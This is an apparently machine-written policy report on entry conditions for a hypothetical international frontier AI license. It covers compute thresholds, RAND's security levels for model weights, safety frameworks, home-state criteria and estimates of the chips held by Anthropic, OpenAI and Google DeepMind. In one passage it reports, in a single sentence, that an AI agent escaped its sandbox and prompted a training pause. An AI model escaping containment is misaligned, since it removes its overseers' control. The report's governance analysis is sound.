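# Which AI Developers and States Would Qualify for a Frontier AI License

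## What a frontier license is and what an applicant would have to show

A frontier license would be a permission to train and run AI systems at or near the highest level of capability, under rules that several states share. No developer holds one, because no body exists to grant it. The idea is modeled on the approval that regulators must already give before rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggested that the largest training runs might eventually need the same approval. The regime behind the license would consist of the agreement between the states, their common standards and the body that inspects compliance.

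*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, 2023) sets out several facts about these systems that support requiring permission in advance. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and users find ways around its safeguards. Because training a model takes far more resources than using it, many people who could never have built a dangerous model can misuse it once it is stolen or published. Liability law takes effect only after harm has occurred.

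There is less agreement on what exactly the license would permit. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divided the life of a frontier model into three stages, which are acquiring chips, training and deployment. A government could issue one license for all three stages or a separate one for each. It could also license only deployment and make that license depend on how the developer had trained the model. Smith thought rules that apply only at deployment would probably leave a gap, because someone could steal a model from a poorly secured computing cluster before anyone had applied to release it.

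Smith was writing about the United States, where he saw the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a new agency as possible licensing bodies. Belfield would add an international layer. National regulators would still grant approvals, so developers would mostly deal with their own governments, but an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that each national system met common standards. States without a certified system could not import advanced AI chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would give the international layer more power by letting a network of government AI safety institutes pause a developer's work if they judged the risks unacceptable.

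National licensing has come closer to reality than either. In June 2026 the US government restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, calls this a de facto licensing scheme. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that industry and the administration might soon converge on a regulator like FINRA, the private body that registers and disciplines American stockbrokers under federal supervision.

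So far, states have only discussed joint controls on frontier AI. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new international body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. That body would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds; Stanciuc does not list licensing among its functions. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Three weeks earlier, a White House official had said that Washington would press the G20 countries not to create any new institutions for governing AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency.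 The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact, which include independent checks on developers but not a license.

So the entry conditions have to come from proposals and national practice. Most of the proposed conditions concern the applicant's computing power, protection of its model against theft, safety practice, and whether the other members of the regime can accept its home state.

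### Compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26 FLOP, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

Regulators care about training compute because they can know it before a run begins. A government would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, as Belfield concedes, but a developer often learns what a model can do only after training. Large runs are also hard to hide because they need big buildings that use a lot of power and are full of chips from a handful of suppliers. Compute is a proxy for capability, and it mainly determines who needs a license, since a developer too small to train a frontier model doesn't need one.

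How many chips does a frontier run take? The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and analysts convert stocks of other chips into "H100-equivalents" by computing power. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. In a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and from other chips, so assume it achieves 35% of the peak:

- 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second
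- 90 days = about 7.8 million seconds
- one chip in 90 days = about 2.7 × 10^21 operations

Dividing 10^26 by that last figure gives about 37,000 chips working on the same model for three months. A 10^25 run needs about 3,700.

These figures are approximate, and a developer has some control over them. Doubling the length of the run halves the number of chips needed. If the chips achieve only half the assumed efficiency, the run needs twice as many. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 33 days if it used all of them for that run. Belfield forecasts that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030 with tens of millions of H100-equivalents. The same calculation gives roughly 73 million for a 90-day run, which is consistent with that chip count.

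If an agreement sets its threshold as a fixed number, more applicants will meet it each year, because chips get faster and companies keep buying more of them. A 10^26 FLOP training run that needs 37,000 H100s would need only about 9,000 chips four times as fast. In September 2024, Belfield treated 10^26 FLOP as larger than any run yet carried out, and wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 four years earlier. If training compute keeps growing at anything like that pace, a threshold that no developer meets when the agreement is written will cover much of the industry a few years later.

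A regime could accept this and inspect more and more developers whose models are no longer near the frontier, or it could change the threshold. Belfield says that the 10^26 threshold is meant to rise so that it catches only a few systems. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want policymakers to be able to replace the measure altogether if need be. But if having the compute is also a condition of entry, each increase in the threshold shuts out whoever was about to qualify. Compute also becomes a worse proxy whenever developers find ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Belfield admits that the case for his whole scheme would be much weaker if such improvements were large enough.

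### Protection of model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A developer starts with random values and adjusts them during training. The resulting file, which is terabytes in size for a frontier model, holds nearly everything the training compute produced.

The file can be copied, which is a serious problem for a license. A thief who gets the weights has no need for the training chips, the data or the expertise. According to RAND (2024), the American research organization, in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, only two things are then missing: enough computing power to run the model, which costs very little per word, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves. The thief can also strip out the safeguards and run the model where nobody is monitoring it. A regime that inspected every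 training run in the world and let the weights leak would have licensed the thief as well. (A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, making an open-weight model, has given up this protection by choice.)

RAND's report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system can probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

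| Level | What the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers trying many targets at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups that are not trying very hard |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
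| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, when they want the weights badly |

SL2 mostly requires ordinary good security practice throughout the company: weights kept on servers and never on laptops, encryption, logs, and outside reviews. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a developer at that level. At SL3, few people have access to the weights, and they can reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, the developer isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte weight file would take 23 days to copy out, which should give the developer time to notice.

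A licensing body would want to know which of RAND's security levels an applicant has reached, but RAND says that deciding which level a real system meets is difficult and even controversial. It describes the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Successful attacks by states mostly stay secret, so an absence of known thefts is only weak evidence that an applicant is secure. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3, and he expected that companies wanting SL4 or SL5 would have to ask their own countries' intelligence services for help.

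RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers another target for theft, the know-how behind a model, which sits in source code, documents and people's heads. A short conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. A rival who learns a better training method this way still has to pay for a training run, but perhaps a much smaller one, so even SL5 protection of the weights would leave a gap in the licensing regime.

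### Safety practice

The easiest evidence for an applicant to produce would be its frontier safety framework, a published document that sets out the developer's rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and for responding when a model crosses a threshold. Two early examples, both published in 2023, are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

A framework typically works as a set of if-then rules. The developer names the capabilities it worries about, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and says which tests it will run and when, and what it will do depending on the results. For example, it may promise that if tests show a model gives real help to an untrained person who wants to make a pathogen, it will protect the weights against stronger attackers and set up safeguards to block such requests before release. Some companies have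 also said they would stop developing a system if testing during training turned up serious problems.

This is a condition because nobody knows in advance what a new model will do, so a regulator cannot check beforehand that it will be safe. The regulator can still check that the developer will examine the model and has committed to act on the findings.

Developers write these rules themselves, though, and run most of the tests. Anderljung and his co-authors also want outside experts to examine the model, release decisions to depend on the assessed risk, and a fresh assessment when important new information turns up after release. Smith would make a license conditional on verified testing at regular intervals during training, before deployment and afterwards. In January 2024, he also thought that the science of such testing was in its infancy. A licensing body could therefore find that an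 applicant has a framework and follows it exactly, and still not know very much about the model. I expect an inspector would learn more from cases in which a developer's own rules set it back, for example by delaying a release.

### The home state

An international body would have no police or courts of its own, so it would need governments to let its inspectors in and to enforce its decision if it withdrew a license. The home state is the state whose law governs the developer and which would answer to the regime for what the developer does. If that state refused inspection, the other members could not verify its promises or the developer's, so even an applicant with excellent security would be of little use to them.

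A developer's own government can be a threat. RAND assumes in its estimates that the thief is a foreign power, but warns that developers will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services act against organizations on their own soil. A government can also interfere without theft, by giving the developer orders. In June 2026 a US export-control decision led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that all users lost access, and that this was a purely American decision that Europe could neither influence nor appeal. Other members of a licensing regime would want to know whether a licensed developer's government could cut off their access in the same way.

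A developer's "home" country can be ambiguous because its legal seat, its chips and whoever controls those chips can be in three different countries. Suppose a company incorporated in France trains its model in a Norwegian data center owned by an American cloud provider. French law governs the company, while Norway can inspect the data center or cut its power. The American provider can end the contract, and the U.S. government can order it to do so.

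Each of the three matters for a different part of the license. Incorporation determines which state answers for the developer's conduct. Location determines who can carry out physical checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that verifying where chips are may involve going to the site and counting them. Control determines who can start or stop a training run. The American rules of 2024, as Belfield describes them, covered all three by requiring notification of large data centers on US soil, frontier training runs, and large foreign jobs in data centers that American companies own.

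Control of a data center can also be divided between its owner and a tenant. Smith's example was OpenAI, which trained its models on Microsoft's hardware. He suggested that Microsoft could hold a license for the data center and OpenAI another for developing the model inside it. If the compute test counted only the chips an applicant owns, the OpenAI of early 2024 would have looked like a small company. If it counted every chip an applicant can use, the same chips could help both Microsoft and OpenAI qualify.

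## Criteria in laws and proposals, and the four tests used here

Most of the numerical thresholds that a licensing regime could borrow come from laws that don't require a license. These laws make developers above a certain size run tests, publish information or file reports, but let them keep building in the meantime. A licensing regime would require developers to qualify before they start.

### Thresholds in law

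The EU's threshold is lower than the American ones. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training compute "is greater than 10^25" FLOP. The model then counts as one with systemic risk. Its provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk, or change the threshold.

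California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a higher threshold and two classes of developer. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has begun training such a model is a frontier developer and must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework.

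The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also covered some models that a developer had made cheaply by training them on a frontier model's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. A developer that had spent heavily on compute with investors' money but had little revenue would have met the original test but not the amended one.

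Congress has not passed an equivalent. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but her revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards, as the newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. (The rival MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would go further.)

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) recommends that a federal law cover only developers that develop models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Counting only AI revenue excludes a large retailer that trains a model on the side, while the spending criterion includes a well-funded laboratory with few customers. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests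 that a threshold based on capabilities might then make more sense. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

| Rule | Training compute | Money | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | None | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million revenue for the fullest duties | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents |
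| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million revenue | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D | Publish a framework and risk reports, hire an independent evaluator, secure the model |

### The same number as a duty and as an entry condition

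Each of these thresholds determines who has to obey rules, and a number that works well for that purpose can work badly as an entry condition.

A company that trained a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $80 million a year and spends $300 million on research would have duties in Europe but none in California or New York. Anthropic's proposal would also exempt it because it earns and spends too little. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would benefit this company, but raising a licensing regime's entry condition from 10^25 to 10^26 would disqualify it.

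A threshold that triggers a duty gives companies a reason to stop just short of it, or to argue that two training runs were separate, while a threshold for entry gives them a reason to cross it, preferably before the regime begins. If states announced a 10^26 entry condition two years in advance, they might prompt the training runs they wanted to control.

If the regime forbids unlicensed runs above the threshold and licenses only developers that already have a model above it, no newcomer can qualify, because it would need a license to train the model that qualifies it for one. A real regime would have to offer newcomers a provisional license, or judge them by their chips and plans instead of their past models.

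It still seems reasonable to me to require some evidence of compute, because inspectors would be scarce and a license might come with benefits, such as access to chips, that members would not want to waste on a company with no prospect of using them. This argument doesn't extend to revenue. A revenue threshold in a law spares small companies the paperwork, but as an entry condition it would be a wealth test, and an applicant's income is very weak evidence of whether it can keep its model weights safe.

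### Proposals that would certify

A state can impose duties on foreign developers mainly by controlling access to its own market. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that many states combine this power. An International AI Organization would certify states whose oversight of AI meets minimum international standards. It would not certify companies, which would answer to their national regulators, as in Belfield's plan. The paper modeled this arrangement on civil aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

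Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and they could also refuse to export AI chips to those states. The organization could make these bans a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading freely with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues point out that states normally have to cooperate to punish another state, whereas under this system they would have to cooperate to avoid doing so.

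States with leading developers would get some protection for their secrets, because foreign inspectors would mostly examine regulators rather than laboratories. States without much regulatory capacity could ask the organization to monitor companies for them. But a careful developer in an uncertified state could only lobby its government or move. Careless developers in certified states would also benefit from their regulator's reputation until someone discovered the problem. The scheme covers only civilian AI, which excludes AI that a state itself builds for its military or intelligence services.

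I doubt the import ban would work as written. A customs officer can't tell which model helped design a pump, and as more companies use AI for ordinary work, the ban would cover almost everything or almost nothing. Export controls on chips are easier to apply.

In a *Financial Times* article of July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze capabilities and risks, and make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Governments and independent technical experts would take part. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, the forum would certify countries and companies, which would gain access to frontier models and markets in return. OpenAI repeated the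 call for a US-led coalition in September, as the UN General Assembly met, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026).

A company could then fail because of its own conduct or its government's. Altman's reward would also depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the models, which in practice means American companies and the US government. SiliconANGLE also raises the problem of verification. Inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant, but very little of a training run is visible from outside the data center.

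*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposes starting with a standards body in the United States alone. The federal government would oversee the body and the industry would mostly pay for it, on the pattern of FINRA. A model would be "Frontier-class" if it scored high enough on a set of benchmarks, which the body would update regularly, and any organization with such a model would be a Frontier Lab. These labs would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The rules could also apply to foreign and open-weight models, but models below the benchmark thresholds would be exempt.

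Benchmarks measure capability more directly than training compute does, so an efficient developer could not avoid the threshold by using fewer chips. But the scores exist only after training, too late to control the training run. A developer might also want its model to score badly to avoid the rules, or to score well for the prestige that Hassabis expects the title to carry. He foresees the second problem and wants the body to write its own secret tests so that developers cannot train for them.

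Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body working before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after he published, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a public agency with stronger powers, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a release if the risk was unacceptable.

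Anthropic's framework, published alongside his essay, gives lawmakers several ways to arrange that power, some much weaker than aircraft certification. In one option, the agency could act only on four listed violations, including missing reports, an unqualified evaluator, and a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer or bar it from deploying further models until it had fixed the problem. Lawmakers could also require the agency to go to court first. Under this option, a developer could go ahead unless the agency intervened, whereas a license applicant would have to wait for approval. Anthropic does suggest licensing the evaluators.

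Amodei's international layer is a coalition of democracies. Members would have to share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and reject AI-powered repression at home. Countries with less in common could join later if they met the coalition's standards. A home state could therefore fail because of how it treats its citizens, even if its inspectors were excellent. Trager and colleagues ask only about oversight of AI, and their organization could more easily admit states that distrust each other.

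The three chief executives agree on outside testing and on American leadership. Axios reports that critics of all three plans fear regulatory capture, meaning the rules would end up protecting the large companies that helped write them. Those companies already have lawyers, security teams and government contacts, which most startups lack. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*, about the offer company leaders made at the G7 summit in June 2026, called Hassabis's proposal for a standards body self-serving but worth building on.

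### What company leaders asked for at the start of December 2026

On November 30, 2026, the leaders of several companies published new demands within hours of each other. VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected them two days later in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

Amodei's proposals were the most detailed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the whole industry. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the government could now block training and use inside the company as well as releases. In June, Amodei had asked only for power over releases. The change brings his plan closer to a license and closes part of the gap Smith saw in rules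 that begin at deployment. Amodei also wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

One of Amodei's proposed speed limits would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen. Anthropic already waits 14 days, Stanton notes, and has moved the start of its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei wants a law because he thinks one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk.

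In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on capability itself as a way for people to keep control of superintelligence. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure. It hasn't said where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules, so nobody can yet apply the proposal as an entry test.

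Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would ruin the makers of small custom models. This objection is weaker against Anthropic's June thresholds, which exempt companies with little AI revenue and modest research budgets, than it would be against a license with a high entry condition. A growing company can manage rules that apply only once it is large, but it can't meet a high entry condition if it needs the license to grow.

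### The four tests

The four tests below were devised for this report. Each has a basis in the texts above, but no law or proposal uses them in this form. Every test has a lenient and a strict setting.

| Test | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Has trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP | Has trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has secured the chips for a larger one |
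| Model weights | Has published security commitments | An outsider has confirmed SL3 or higher, and the developer keeps its strongest weights unpublished |
| Safety practice | Has published a frontier safety framework | Outsiders test its models before release, and it has a C or better in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index |
| Home state | Has the power to inspect and stop a developer | Also accepts inspection from outside |

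An applicant has to pass all four tests, because a good result on one can't make up for failing another. The applicant also carries the burden of proof, so missing evidence counts against it.

**Compute.** The lenient threshold comes from the EU and Anthropic, and the strict one from California. The strict setting also considers whether a developer can train another large model, since one that trained a single large model and then ran out of money is no longer at the frontier. By the earlier calculation, a 90-day run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 110,000 H100-equivalents. Chips count for the developer that has the right to train on them, whether it owns or rents them, which avoids counting the same chips for both a cloud company and its tenant. As entry conditions, both settings favor developers that have already trained a large model, so a real regime would need a route for newcomers. Few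 developers publish their training compute, so the test often has to use outside estimates, and an estimate close to the threshold can't show whether a developer passes.

**Model weights.** The two settings roughly follow the division in Anthropic's framework, where a developer describes its security program publicly in general terms and gives the agency the details on request. The lenient setting requires only the public description. A developer that publishes the weights of its strongest model can pass the lenient setting by explaining how it protects what it keeps private, but it fails the strict setting however good its security is.

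The outside confirmation could come from an auditor or a government agency. Two auditors might place the same company at different RAND levels. A company may also have good reasons to keep its auditor's findings secret. It can therefore fail this test because its security is weak or because it hasn't disclosed the evidence, and the public record doesn't always show which.

**Safety practice.** California's law already requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can easily meet the lenient setting. That setting mostly separates them from developers elsewhere that have published nothing. The strict setting requires that outsiders have access to the model before release, because a review that starts on release day can find problems but can't delay the release.

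**Home state.** The lenient setting requires a state to be able both to inspect developers and to stop them, and a state may have only one of these powers. The US government showed that it could stop a developer when it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026, but that didn't show it could inspect one. The strict setting borrows from Trager and colleagues the idea that somebody outside the country should check the national system. No body exists to send such inspectors, so the evidence is indirect and consists mainly of what governments have signed, proposed or refused.

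### The index as a pass mark

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Its AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026.

In the 2025 editions, the reviewers graded each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The overall grade was an average. The institute gathered public documents and sent the companies a survey.

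The index is especially useful here because the same people apply the same questions to American and Chinese companies. But it was designed to embarrass companies into doing better, not to serve as a pass mark, and using it as one causes several problems.

A pass mark can separate two companies that hardly differ. Google DeepMind got a C- in the Summer 2025 edition and a C in the Winter 2025 edition, so with a pass mark of C it would have failed in July and passed in December. The exact mark mattered little for the weaker companies. In the Winter edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and the other five companies got a D or lower, so any pass mark from D+ to C would have admitted only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

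An average can also hide the failure that a licensing body would care about most. In the Summer 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that outperforms people. Anthropic and OpenAI still got a C or better overall, partly because of their grades in areas such as information sharing. Some indicators, such as those on users' privacy, have little to do with a license.

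The index's evidence is six months old by December 2026. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its sandbox, and the index covers neither event. The index grades only nine companies. Any other company fails the strict setting because it has no grade, so that result reflects the index's coverage as much as the company.

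The institute that grades the developers also campaigns on AI policy. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. A government whose developers got a D could object that a campaigning group had designed the assessment, and the objection would be hard to dismiss. A real regime would need examiners appointed by its members. Until then, the index is a rough substitute, and a failure under the strict setting is more doubtful when it rests only on a company's grade than when the company has never let an outsider test its models.

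## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, makes Gemini. They have the three highest overall grades in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, and a regime that rejected all three would have few serious candidates left. The home-state test depends on the US government, not the companies, so this section gives results only for compute, model weights and safety practice.

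### How much compute each company has

None of the three publishes a count of its chips. The best public figures are estimates for December 2025 from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. They include the chips each company uses to serve customers as well as those it uses for research and training. The last column uses the earlier result that a 90-day run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

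| Company | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of its chips that such a run would take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 5–9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 4–11% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6–13% |

OpenAI's figure is the firmest because the company has disclosed how much power its data centers could draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into chips. An H100 takes about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Each chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 servers takes about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia had been selling a few months earlier, which gives roughly 900 H100-equivalents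 per megawatt, or about 1.7 million in all. The true number would be lower if the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other overheads, a possibility Epoch AI puts at 10%.

It also checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending of $16.3 billion in 2025. At the prices of the time, that suggests 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

Anthropic's figure is less certain. It starts from an OpenAI memo to its investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI, as a rival, may have had reasons to skew the number. About half of Anthropic's capacity is probably Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than the rest of its fleet, so Epoch AI counts about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total near a million is plausible.

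Anthropic's spending fits Epoch AI's range less well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, although it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power according to the memo. If the two had paid the same price per chip, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, which is below Epoch AI's range. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or Amazon's and Google's chips may be cheaper than Nvidia's.

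Google DeepMind's compute is hard to estimate because it depends on how much of Google's stock the division gets. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks about 3.4 million were running. Google's parent company has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, which rents chips and sells AI services to other businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which works out to 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million. DeepMind's range is the widest because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, the two shares involve a lot of guesswork.

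These numbers are a year old, and the companies have grown quickly since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped enough of them in the third quarter alone to equal 2 million H100s, though some will serve Google's customers rather than DeepMind.

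In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, equating this to about four times as much computing power as a year earlier. That growth would put OpenAI near 7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic near 5 million. These figures are projections, but even on the lowest estimates for 2025, all three developers could have carried out a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

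The compute test also depends on what a developer has already trained, and chips show only what it could have trained. OpenAI passes the lenient setting on GPT-4 alone, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. For later models the evidence is indirect. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025. At that rate, a developer that started at GPT-4's level would have passed 10^26 FLOP a little over a year later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mentions in a footnote that the company addresses the requirements of California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. That law applies only to developers that have begun training a model above 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that Anthropic has done so.

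All three therefore pass the lenient setting comfortably and, based on outside estimates, also pass the strict one. A licensing body could ask for the training records instead of relying on estimates.

### Whether rented chips should count

Google owns most of the chips that DeepMind uses, while Anthropic and OpenAI own almost none of theirs. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent data center capacity from a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighboring Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025.

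A license that required developers to own their data centers would exclude Anthropic and OpenAI but admit Google, regardless of how carefully each builds AI. It would also push Anthropic and OpenAI to buy data centers quickly. Both are already planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

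Accepting any lease would be too loose. Renting 110,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days comes to about 240 million chip-hours, which would cost $320 million to $460 million at the hourly prices Epoch AI uses ($1.34 to $1.95). An investor-backed company with no other qualifications could afford that lease and have no chips left by the next inspection.

A tenant also depends on the owner for its security, because the owner decides who enters the building and some of RAND's stronger measures need the owner's cooperation. Anthropic's landlord at Colossus 1 is xAI, a competitor that got a failing grade in the safety index. If the regime licensed Anthropic but refused xAI, Anthropic would be training models in an unlicensed developer's building.

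That might be acceptable if the regime licensed data centers and models separately, as Smith suggested, since xAI could be a poor model developer and still competently run a data center for other companies. In any case, Anthropic would have plenty of chips left if it lost Colossus 1.

So rented chips should count if the lease outlasts the training run, allows inspections, and requires the owner to warn the regime before ending it. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, so it could probably meet the first condition. It is less clear whether its suppliers or Anthropic's would accept inspectors, because nobody has asked them to yet.

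DeepMind's access to chips is also less secure than Google's ownership of them suggests. Google decides each year how to divide its chips, and it could give some of DeepMind's share to paying cloud customers, including Anthropic. A licensing regime would have to treat Google as the applicant, because DeepMind can't promise chips that Google controls. Epoch AI notes that Google has also rented capacity from SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

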